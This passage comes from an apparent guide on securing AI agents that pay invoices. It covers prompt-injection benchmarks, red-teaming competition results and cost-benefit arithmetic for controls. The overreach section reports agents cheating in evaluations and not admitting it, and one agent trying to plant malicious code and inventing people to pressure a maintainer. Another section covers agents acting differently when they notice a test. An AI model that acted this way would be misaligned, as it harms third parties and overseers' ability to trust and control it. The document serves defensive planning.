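The 4% measures how often attackers can mislead the model, while the 0.1% measures how often they can harm the company. If the manufacturer recorded only the lower figure, it wouldn't notice that a single check had stopped 39 attacks. The call that got through probably did so because the check lacks a rule, which a programmer can add. Eight refusals caused no alarm, perhaps because the log service raises one only when the check refuses more than three calls in one run. The agent also handled fewer invoices correctly under attack, so an outsider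 who can't steal anything might still delay payments.

In a further test, the testers replace the model with a short script that requests the worst calls they can think of, such as paying an unknown account or reading the payroll. This shows how the authorisation check, the limits and the alarms perform when an attacker fully controls the agent's choices. Fixed rules produce the same outcome each time, so the results remain useful when the manufacturer changes models.

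### AgentDojo and the hijacking study of January 2025

A company can use existing tests alongside its own. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents against indirect prompt injection. Its four environments cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In each scenario, the agent is given a legitimate task and encounters data containing a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task. Companies can install Inspect Evals' version, *AgentDojo*, which measures both how much useful work the agent completes and how well it resists attacks.

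In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks for this model and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

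The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than the attacks in a fixed test set.

CAISI also found that an average can hide the most serious risks. Five planted tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, succeeded 57% of the time on average. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. Stealing files worked much less often but would do far more damage than the harmless email. The manufacturer should calculate a separate rate for each harmful outcome on its list, because many failed attempts to provoke an odd reply could otherwise make false payments look rare.

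### The two public competitions

Several AI companies and AISI have also sponsored competitions in which members of the public attack agents for prize money. The company Gray Swan ran the first large one in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attempted 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules in all the ways the organisers had specified.

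Indirect attacks, which arrive in the material an agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Indirect attacks aimed at a forbidden action succeeded in 36.8% of sessions. The indirect-attack figures are more relevant to accounts payable, since suppliers reach the agent only through documents and emails. They are also much higher than the success rate of individual attempts, which was about 3.4%.

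The organisers later selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt at each kind of violation, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten attempts at each, the share approached 100% for most models.

A second competition tested 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

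Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models in the competition and staff among the paper's authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, so it would have been hard to favour one. The attackers could place only one text in each conversation and couldn't follow it up. But they had some advantages over real attackers, since they could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

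A buyer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in a separate evaluation, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. CAISI is an American government body, so readers might suspect bias. The competition only partly supports CAISI's finding, because participants broke both DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario where they could test them.

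The testers' skill also matters. The most widely useful attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one person had contributed every example of it. If the manufacturer's own IT staff find nothing in an afternoon of testing, the reason may be inexperience. The test report should record who attacked the agent, for how long, and what they knew about it.

### Results for the models of 2026

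The newest models did well against known attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and the published rates seem to show rapid progress:

| Test | Models | What the percentage counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Test cases, one attempt each | 11% with the best existing attack, 81% with the best new one |
| First competition, spring 2025 | 22 models | Sessions with an indirect attack | 27.1% |
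| Second competition | 13 models from 2025 | All attempts, including early drafts of attacks | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Fixed attack cases | 1.5% and 0% |

But each test counted something different, and only CAISI and the competitions had people adapt their attacks to the models. A fairer comparison uses the same attacks on an older and a newer model. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That is progress, though nobody had written those attacks for the newer model.

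The choice of attacks can also make an agent look far more secure than it is. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed commercial models they tested. A company that tested one of those commercial models with only these attacks could expect about 0% of them to work and would learn almost nothing. But attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A good test set therefore includes attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. Companies can ask the researchers for an evaluation on their full collection.

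### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

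| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly. When CAISI repeated the attacks for each of its five planted tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. For independent attempts that each have a 57% chance of success, the formula gives 98.5% after five attempts and almost 100% after 25.

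The average success rate CAISI measured rose only from 57% for one attempt to 80% after 25, probably because some attacks almost never work in a given situation, however often the attacker repeats them. Suppose an attack has no chance in 20% of cases and a 71% chance per attempt in the rest. Its average success rate would match CAISI's figures, at 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25. CAISI's cases were probably less clear-cut, but the example shows why an average rate is a poor predictor of what repetition will achieve in any one case.

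Attack attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. In the second competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The low rate therefore mainly measures how hard it is to find a working attack. An attacker who has found one with a 50% chance of success has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

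The formula ignores that an attacker who fails can also change the wording. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants didn't run out of ideas. The manufacturer's testers should report how many attempts they needed for their first success and how often that attack works when they repeat it. They should also test whether the authorisation check stops the attack every time, since the agent may read the same email again in the next day's run.

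### Overreach with no attacker present

An agent may also exceed its task when nobody is trying to manipulate it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. The models had to find hidden text in simulated systems, and the tasks had clear rules and an intended route to each solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". Testers therefore have to inspect what an agent did rather than ask it.

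A week after publishing these results, AISI discovered a more serious case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

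Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which overreached in about one in five of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. A company that tests agents should therefore restore its copy of the system to the same starting state before each run and prevent agents in different runs from communicating.

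A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which gave them a reason to look for another route. This explains only part of the behaviour, since other agents overreached even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents thought the test was fictional. It is also unknown how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

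In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own assessment, which found that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated company coding tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells software security, but its figures match OpenAI's statement that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol.

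Both results may be correct, because the tasks differed. An agent that behaves well during routine programming may still overreach in a simulation that offers it an attractive shortcut. Even in OpenAI's simulation, the flagged cases included using a credential to read private messages and bypassing a safeguard for live systems. The manufacturer therefore can't predict from a supplier's overall score how the agent will behave when an invoice is hard to process.

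The manufacturer can find out by giving its agent honest but awkward cases:

| Situation in the copy | Acceptable result | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice refers to an order that doesn't exist | The agent passes it to the clerk | It attaches the invoice to another order |
| A disputed invoice is about to miss the thirty-day target | It stays open | The agent marks it as settled |
| The accounting system refuses a call | The agent reports the refusal | It looks for another way to make the same change |
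| A file it can read contains a decoy password | The agent leaves the password alone | It tries to log in with it |

In some of these cases, the agent can't complete the task within its rules, and the test checks whether it stops. The testers should mark these cases clearly and check that all the others have a permitted solution. Otherwise they may repeat AISI's mistake and find a fault in the test rather than in the agent.

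### Changes that call for a new test

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but CAISI's new attacks defeated it easily. Even a setting can change the results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same attacks against the Kimi K2 model, 30% worked on the version that reasons before it answers and 35% on the version that doesn't.

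| Change | What the manufacturer should test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or setting | All normal and attacked runs, and the awkward cases |
| New instructions, or a new prompt for the reader | All normal and attacked runs, and the awkward cases |
| New tool, or a new description of an existing tool | Every harmful outcome the tool could cause, alone or with other tools |
| Wider permission or higher limit | The script that requests forbidden calls, then the attacks aimed at the new power |
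| New source of outsiders' text | Attacks through that source |

The manufacturer could also repeat the tests every three months and after any report of an attack on a similar agent, since attackers' methods change even if the agent doesn't. It can keep every attack that has worked on its system and rerun them all automatically after each small change. Skilled testers then need to write new attacks only for larger changes.

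A supplier may update the model or a tool without asking the manufacturer. The manufacturer should choose a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and compare each tool's description with the one it tested. If the model or a description has changed, the host program can hold payments for the clerk to review until the tests are complete.

### Models that notice a test

A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may change their behaviour to get good results during an evaluation. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. If an agent leaves a decoy password alone only because the situation looks artificial, the test will underestimate the risk in daily work. A test can also overestimate the risk, because an agent that thinks the situation is fictional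 may do things it would avoid in a real company.

Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated part of its research system. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

The manufacturer can at least avoid obvious signs of a test, such as a supplier called "Test Company 1", an empty mailbox or an invoice for exactly €1,000,000. Its copy of the live system should have the usual volume of email, ordinary mistakes and several months of history, with the names and numbers changed. The manufacturer can also compare how the agent behaves in the copy and in the live system. If the agent requests forbidden calls in 0.5% of normal test runs but 3% of real ones, the test has missed something,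 whether or not the agent recognised the test.

### Why a pass can't replace limits on authority

If the agent withstands 1,000 attacks, the finance department may ask IT to let it edit suppliers' bank details again, but the agent could still be vulnerable. If each attack had an independent 0.1% chance of success, all 1,000 would fail about 37% of the time. The testers also chose the attacks, and a real attacker would look for a method they hadn't considered or a channel they hadn't tested.

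Christodorescu and colleagues point out that engineers can formally verify some security properties of conventional software, but nobody can prove that a language model will always follow a policy. The manufacturer can check the accounting system's code to confirm that the agent's tool has no field for an account number, but it can't confirm by inspecting the model that no email will ever mislead the model.

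If an attack misleads the model, the agent's narrow permissions still limit the damage. A good test result might justify raising the limit for matched payments from €200 to €1,000, because the daily limit caps the loss. IT should refuse the request to restore access to bank details, since the agent doesn't need that access to pay invoices.

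## Justifying the cost before the threat is certain

A finance director may ask why the company should pay now for narrow permissions, logs and tests when the attacks they protect against may not become common until 2028 or 2030. Even without knowing which forecast is right, the company can calculate how likely a loss would have to be for a control to pay for itself, then judge whether the real likelihood is higher or lower.

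### Expected loss and the break-even chance

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance each year that someone will misuse its agents and cause a loss of £4 million. Its expected loss is 5% of £4 million, or £200,000 a year. Controls that cost £80,000 a year and remove 60% of that risk would reduce the expected loss by £120,000, which is £40,000 more than they cost.

If *C* is the yearly cost of the controls, *r* the share of the risk they remove and *L* the loss, the break-even chance is

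*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*) = £80,000 / (0.6 × £4,000,000) ≈ 3.3%

The company doesn't have to know whether the chance is 5% or 8%. It only has to judge whether to expect more than about one such loss in 30 years. The other inputs matter just as much:

| Change to the example | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £120,000 | +£40,000 | 3.3% |
| The chance is 2% | £48,000 | −£32,000 | 3.3% |
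| The chance is 10% | £240,000 | +£160,000 | 3.3% |
| The loss is £3.13 million | £93,900 | +£13,900 | 4.3% |
| The loss is £1 million | £30,000 | −£50,000 | 13.3% |
| The controls remove 30% of the risk | £60,000 | −£20,000 | 6.7% |
| The controls cost £150,000 | £120,000 | −£30,000 | 6.3% |

The £3.13 million is the average cost of a UK data breach in IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). The original £4 million is closer to IBM's averages for British energy companies (£4.03 million) and services companies (£4.23 million). These averages cover every kind of breach, so a company should also estimate its own likely costs, such as money paid to a fraudster, days without deliveries, legal fees and lost customers. Costs also differ between countries. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) gives IBM's US average as $11.5 million, more than twice the global average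 of $4.99 million. If the loss doubles and the controls cost the same, the break-even chance halves.

Surveys of attacks can make the yearly chance of a serious loss look far too high. In the British government's survey for 2025–26, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack, but only 5% reported lost revenue or share value as a result, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Multiplying a £4 million loss by 43% would assume that every breach or attack, even a phishing email, causes a loss of that size.

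A wide range of estimates is less of a problem than it seems. If the security team thinks that chances of 1% and 9% are equally plausible, the expected loss is the same as with a 5% chance. The range matters if the company could soon learn which figure is right, or if it could not survive the loss.

The 60% is probably the least reliable input. A control may stop 99% of attacks in a test and still remove much less of the risk, because attackers can choose another route. Controls also overlap. Suppose the company has bought the first set, which leaves an expected loss of £80,000, and a vendor offers a second set that would remove 60% of the remainder for another £80,000 a year. The second set would prevent only £48,000 of losses, so the company should decline it, even though it would have been worth buying on its own.

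Companies won't quickly learn from experience whether their security spending was justified. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) told a US congressional subcommittee that companies can't observe the losses they prevent, so good security leaves little evidence of its value. He still wanted them to make estimates, because he expected companies that apply economic reasoning to do better on average than those that ignore it.

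### The Gordon–Loeb result

Gordon had already worked on the question of how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a company that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or an accounts payable ledger. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds without further security, and *T* the loss multiplied by the chance of an attack. If the company spends *z*, the probability of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is

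[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *T* − *z*

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. In one example, the expected loss starts at $400,000. The first $100,000 of spending halves it to $200,000. A second $100,000 would reduce it only to about $133,000, a saving of about $67,000. The best amount is therefore $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

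Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of functions for *S*. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without further security. For the British company, 1/*e* of £200,000 is about £73,600, slightly less than the £80,000 its controls cost. Buying them would still leave the company £40,000 better off than doing nothing. But if the model fits and the company can buy the controls in smaller portions, the last few thousand pounds probably aren't worth spending.

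Gordon and Loeb derive the 37% limit by assuming that even a small sum buys some protection, that each further pound buys less, and that the company already has basic security, so new measures have no fixed cost. If £30,000 of the £80,000 were a fixed cost, the limit would rise from 37% to about 52% of the expected loss, or £103,600. They also assume that the company cares only about the average outcome, but a small company has reason to spend more if a £4 million loss would bankrupt it.

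In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's mathematical conditions but make it worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure came close to 100%. He started from threats that a company can remove completely if it spends enough. Some controls on agents come close to this, such as a payment tool without a field for the account number. Gordon and Loeb's 37% figure is therefore a useful warning against spending almost as much as the expected loss, but a poor way to set a budget.

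In one of the model's two families, the most vulnerable information isn't worth protecting because each improvement costs too much. A company with an agent that reads anyone's email and can change almost anything may be in a similar position. It would do better to withdraw the agent's access than to pay to guard it.

### Lead time as a reason to start early

A calculation for a single year leaves out how long the controls take to build. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a rule for a similar problem in cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, but nobody knows when one will exist. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years a company needs to move to encryption that resists quantum computers, and *z* the years until such a computer exists. The company should start now if

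*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, moving to new encryption takes 5 years, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. An attacker could copy records encrypted the old way just before the move ends and read them when the computer arrives, three years before they are due to stop being secret.

Mosca's rule concerns encryption, and applying it to agents is only an analogy. Here *x* could be how many years a connection between an agent and another system stays in use, *y* the years until the company builds every new connection with proper controls, and *z* the years until attacks on agents become common. Suppose the manufacturer needs one year to introduce separate identities and narrow tools, and its connections typically last three years. If attacks become common at the end of 2028, two years from now, then 3 + 1 > 2, and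 agents with the old, broad permissions would still be running. If attacks become common only at the end of 2030, four years from now, the two sides are equal and the manufacturer has no time to spare.

The analogy works best for logs, because a company cannot recreate logs it never kept. If the manufacturer discovers in 2029 that a fraud began in 2027, it will need its 2027 logs to find out what the agent read.

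Comparing the cost of acting now with the expected cost of waiting also works fairly well for connections, which are expensive to rebuild. Suppose a separate identity and narrow tools add €5,000 to the cost of a new connection, but €20,000 if programmers have to add them later. Building them in from the start is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them later is above 5,000/20,000, or 25%.

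Agents otherwise have little in common with stolen data awaiting decryption. The manufacturer can switch off a risky agent the day it learns of a new attack, but it cannot recall a copied file. The threat from agents also has no single arrival date. Agents have already exposed passwords and deleted a database, so for those harms the time until the threat arrives, *z*, is zero and the company needs no forecast. Lead time is a good reason to start keeping logs and to design new connections carefully, but a weak reason to buy every available control in 2026.

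### The case for waiting

In 2003 Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued that a company can be right to postpone security spending. They used the theory of real options, which puts a value on being able to make, postpone or abandon an investment. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues, 2015) repeats their example. A company has already set aside $1.5 million for basic security and could spend another $1 million on consultants for the year, with no refund if it cancels. The consultants would save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month it will know which.

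| Decision | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hire them now | 12 × $120,000 − $1,000,000 | $440,000 |
| Wait a month, then hire them only if the savings are high | 0.5 × (11 × $200,000 − $1,000,000) | $600,000 |

Waiting is worth $160,000 more than hiring at once, because the manufacturer avoids paying for the consultants if they would save it too little. But this holds only if it learns the answer quickly. If that took three months, the expected gain from waiting would be 0.5 × (9 × $200,000 − $1,000,000) = $400,000, less than from hiring at once, partly because the consultants charge the same fee however late they start. The manufacturer can't be sure that it will learn how often criminals will attack agents in another month, or even another year.

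Waiting is also worth less when a decision is easy to reverse. The manufacturer has good reason to postpone signing a five-year contract for an agent security platform, but little reason to postpone removing a permission that an administrator can restore in minutes.

A company can also reduce its uncertainty while it waits. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations*, a paper on cybersecurity investment, criticises classic models for ignoring this possibility. An inventory, a log of refused calls and a small test would each improve the manufacturer's estimate of the risk at little cost.

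Information from other companies can help too. In a second version of the consultants example, the company joins a group whose members share details of their breaches, and can then predict with 85% accuracy whether the savings will be high. If it hires the consultants immediately when it predicts high savings, and otherwise waits a month, its expected gain rises to $646,000.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend similar cooperation in their chapter on future risks. They want companies to share their test findings and help build a shared understanding of the threats. They warn that existing catalogues of threats concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Tests of agents are also still immature, since a minor change of wording can alter the result. To find the causes of an incident, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory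 (CAST), a method related to STPA.

Unfinished standards are another reason to wait. NIST hasn't published its practice guide on agent identity, and the common field names for agent logs may still change. A company that builds an elaborate system now may have to rebuild it in two years. A filter tuned to one model's weaknesses may also lose much of its value when the company changes models, whereas a daily payment limit works with any model.

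### Measures to adopt now and measures to defer

The manufacturer can apply these arguments to each measure separately:

| Measure | When it pays off | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, strong authentication and backups | Today, even without agents | Do it now |
| Inventory, fewer permissions and payment limits | Today, since they also limit honest mistakes | Do it now |
| A short record of every tool call | At the first incident or audit | Start now, because nobody can recreate it |
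| A separate identity for each agent | Whenever someone has to stop one agent | Build it into new agents now and convert old ones gradually |
| Separating the reading of outsiders' text from payments and messages | Today, for the few agents that do both | Do it now for those agents |
| Staff who watch agents day and night | Only if attacks become frequent and fast | Wait for a trigger |
| Outside specialists to attack every new version | Only under the forecasts, unless the agent has dangerous powers | Wait for a trigger |
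| Labels on all company data | Only if many agents share data and attacks are common | Defer |
| Permission budgets that adjust automatically | Once someone has shown that they work | Defer |
| Conversion of all logs to a common format | Once the format is stable | Defer |

The manufacturer should write down in advance which events would trigger the decision, or it may keep postponing it. Suitable triggers include a confirmed theft through an agent at a similar company, a demand from an insurer, and a plan to let the agent release larger payments.

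### Ordinary weaknesses

A security manager with little money could object that agents are a distraction, because most attackers still get in through ordinary weaknesses. The evidence largely supports this. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly analysis of real breaches, and the 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The previous year's figure was 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

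Many companies leave known security flaws unfixed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay, was involved in 48% of breaches.

Ordinary faults also cause many breaches of AI systems. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's global study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) lists the two most common causes, at 27% each, as badly configured cloud services and compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins.

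The objection is right about the order of spending. Patching, strong authentication and backups should come first, and they also protect against attackers' own agents, which mostly exploit known weaknesses. Patching quickly now matters more because, according to Verizon, AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The company should therefore start with systems reachable from the internet.

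Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof, such as a security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. The company should also ask its suppliers about it. Help Net Security reports that third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon analysed, and that only 23% of the third parties had fully closed the gaps in multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Backups let a company recover from ransomware or from an agent that deletes a database, if neither the attacker nor the agent can delete the backups.

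These basics don't stop a deceived agent from misusing a valid credential. Verizon's figures also predate the newest models, and by 2025 companies had probably given agents too little power for breaches through agents to be common.

Many measures belong to both basic security and agent security, so companies only partly have to choose between the two. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends least privilege, multi-factor authentication, monitoring and layered defences against AI-enabled attacks. Osborne Clarke points out that none of this advice is unique to such attacks.

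### Vendors' figures and claims nobody can refute

Many of the figures come from companies that profit from concern about AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents record breach costs and then recommends securing agents' identities, and IBM sells security products and consulting. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says security teams quietly use IBM's study to justify their next budget.

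Publicity seems to affect budgets. In IBM's follow-up survey, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced models can do in cyber attacks. In the main survey, 64% planned to spend more after a breach. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may not mean much, and plans to spend more are not evidence that the money will reduce risk.

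IBM also reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security than at those that use none. Heavy users may also have larger security teams and better backups, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

Alarming totals can lead a company to buy the wrong control. A quarter of the malicious breaches in IBM's study involved AI, but the most common method, at 45%, was impersonation with deepfakes (faked voices, images or video). Calling the finance director back on a known number would stop a faked call from her, but controls on the company's own agent would not. Costs are also not rising everywhere, since IBM found that the average cost of a UK breach fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million even as AI-driven attacks increased 56% globally.

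The break-even calculation gives a buyer some protection because it doesn't depend on the vendor's forecast. The buyer can concentrate on the share of risk the product removes, and should ask which attacks the product stopped, who chose those attacks, and how the same agent performed without the product.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described a more general problem in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). A single break-in can prove that a control is not sufficient, but no observation can prove that a control is unnecessary, because a company that goes ten years without it and has no breach may just have been lucky. Lists of recommended controls therefore tend to grow, and it is hard to argue for removing anything.

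The manufacturer can test much of the advice about agents, including the rule that every agent needs its own identity. For example, it can time the shutdown of one agent with and without a separate identity, or run the same attacks with a filter switched on and off. If the filter makes no measurable difference in two rounds of tests, the manufacturer can stop paying for it. The filter might have stopped an attack that nobody tried, but the money can go to a control with a demonstrated effect.

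### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

The cheapest option may be to follow the joint guidance and keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and tests mature, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want organisations to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. The manufacturer, for instance, could pay its fixed monthly rent by standing order instead of using an agent.

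This restraint means the company gives up a benefit, which may be small. Suppose the clerk takes one minute to release each of the 40 small payments a day. Letting the payment program release them would save about 167 hours over 250 working days, worth roughly €5,800 a year at €35 an hour. If the extra tests, monitoring and expected losses would cost more than that, the clerk should keep releasing the payments herself. The agent can still match the invoices, which probably saves more time.

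A task that looks harmless may still need broad access. An agent that only summarises meetings might read about salaries, redundancies and a planned takeover. Employees may also use AI tools that the company hasn't approved. Verizon found that the share of employees who often use AI tools at work rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and unapproved use is now the third most common cause of accidental data leaks in its figures. Attackers' agents will also probe companies that don't use agents. A company that follows the agencies' advice therefore still needs basic security, an inventory and an approved tool for everyday work, but it can postpone most of the expensive controls on agents.

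### What regulators, standards bodies and insurers require

Some obligations apply whatever a company thinks of the forecasts. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are already in force. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But a three-year contract signed now for an agent that screens job applicants would run well past the December 2027 date, so it should already provide for logs and human oversight.

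NIST plans a series of "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed one for single agents and another for systems with several agents. Private companies will mostly be free to ignore the overlays, although large customers may copy them into contracts.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. A company that keeps an inventory of its agents with named owners, limits their permissions and records its tests has much of the evidence that a customer might request under the framework.

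Insurers can affect the spending decision more directly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy. Cyber and crime policies have their own wording, so a company should ask its insurer in writing whether it would pay if an AI agent sent money to a fraudster without anyone breaking into a system.

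Whether the insurance policy covers losses caused by agents can reverse the result of the expected-loss calculation. If it would cover £3 million of the £4 million loss, the British company would bear only £1 million, and the £80,000 controls would save it £30,000 a year. If the policy excludes such losses, the company would bear the full £4 million, and the same controls would save it £120,000 a year.

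### An order of work for a small budget

A company with one or two IT employees can begin with the work that pays off whether or not the forecasts come true:

| Step | Work | Sign that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the flaws that attackers already exploit, starting with systems exposed to the internet | None of these systems has such a flaw for more than a few days |
| 2 | Require multi-factor authentication for email, remote access, cloud services and administrators | A stolen password alone opens none of them |
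| 3 | Keep a backup that no agent or everyday account can delete | Staff have restored the accounting system from it |
| 4 | List all agents, and switch off those that nobody will answer for | Every remaining agent has a named owner |
| 5 | Remove unneeded permissions and stored passwords, and limit payments and messages | A script that requests forbidden calls receives only refusals |
| 6 | Record every tool call, and practise stopping an agent | The person on duty can stop it and find out what it did that morning |
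| 7 | Give each new agent its own identity, and convert old agents when programmers next work on them | Disabling one agent stops no other program |
| 8 | Run known attacks against any agent that reads outsiders' text | The company knows which attacks misled the model and what stopped them |

Confirming every change of bank details by telephone needs almost no budget, so accounts payable can start on the first day. If the money runs out after step 3, the company should restrict its agents to reading non-sensitive data until it can afford the remaining steps. It should pay for outside specialists only when it wants an agent to take irreversible actions on its own.
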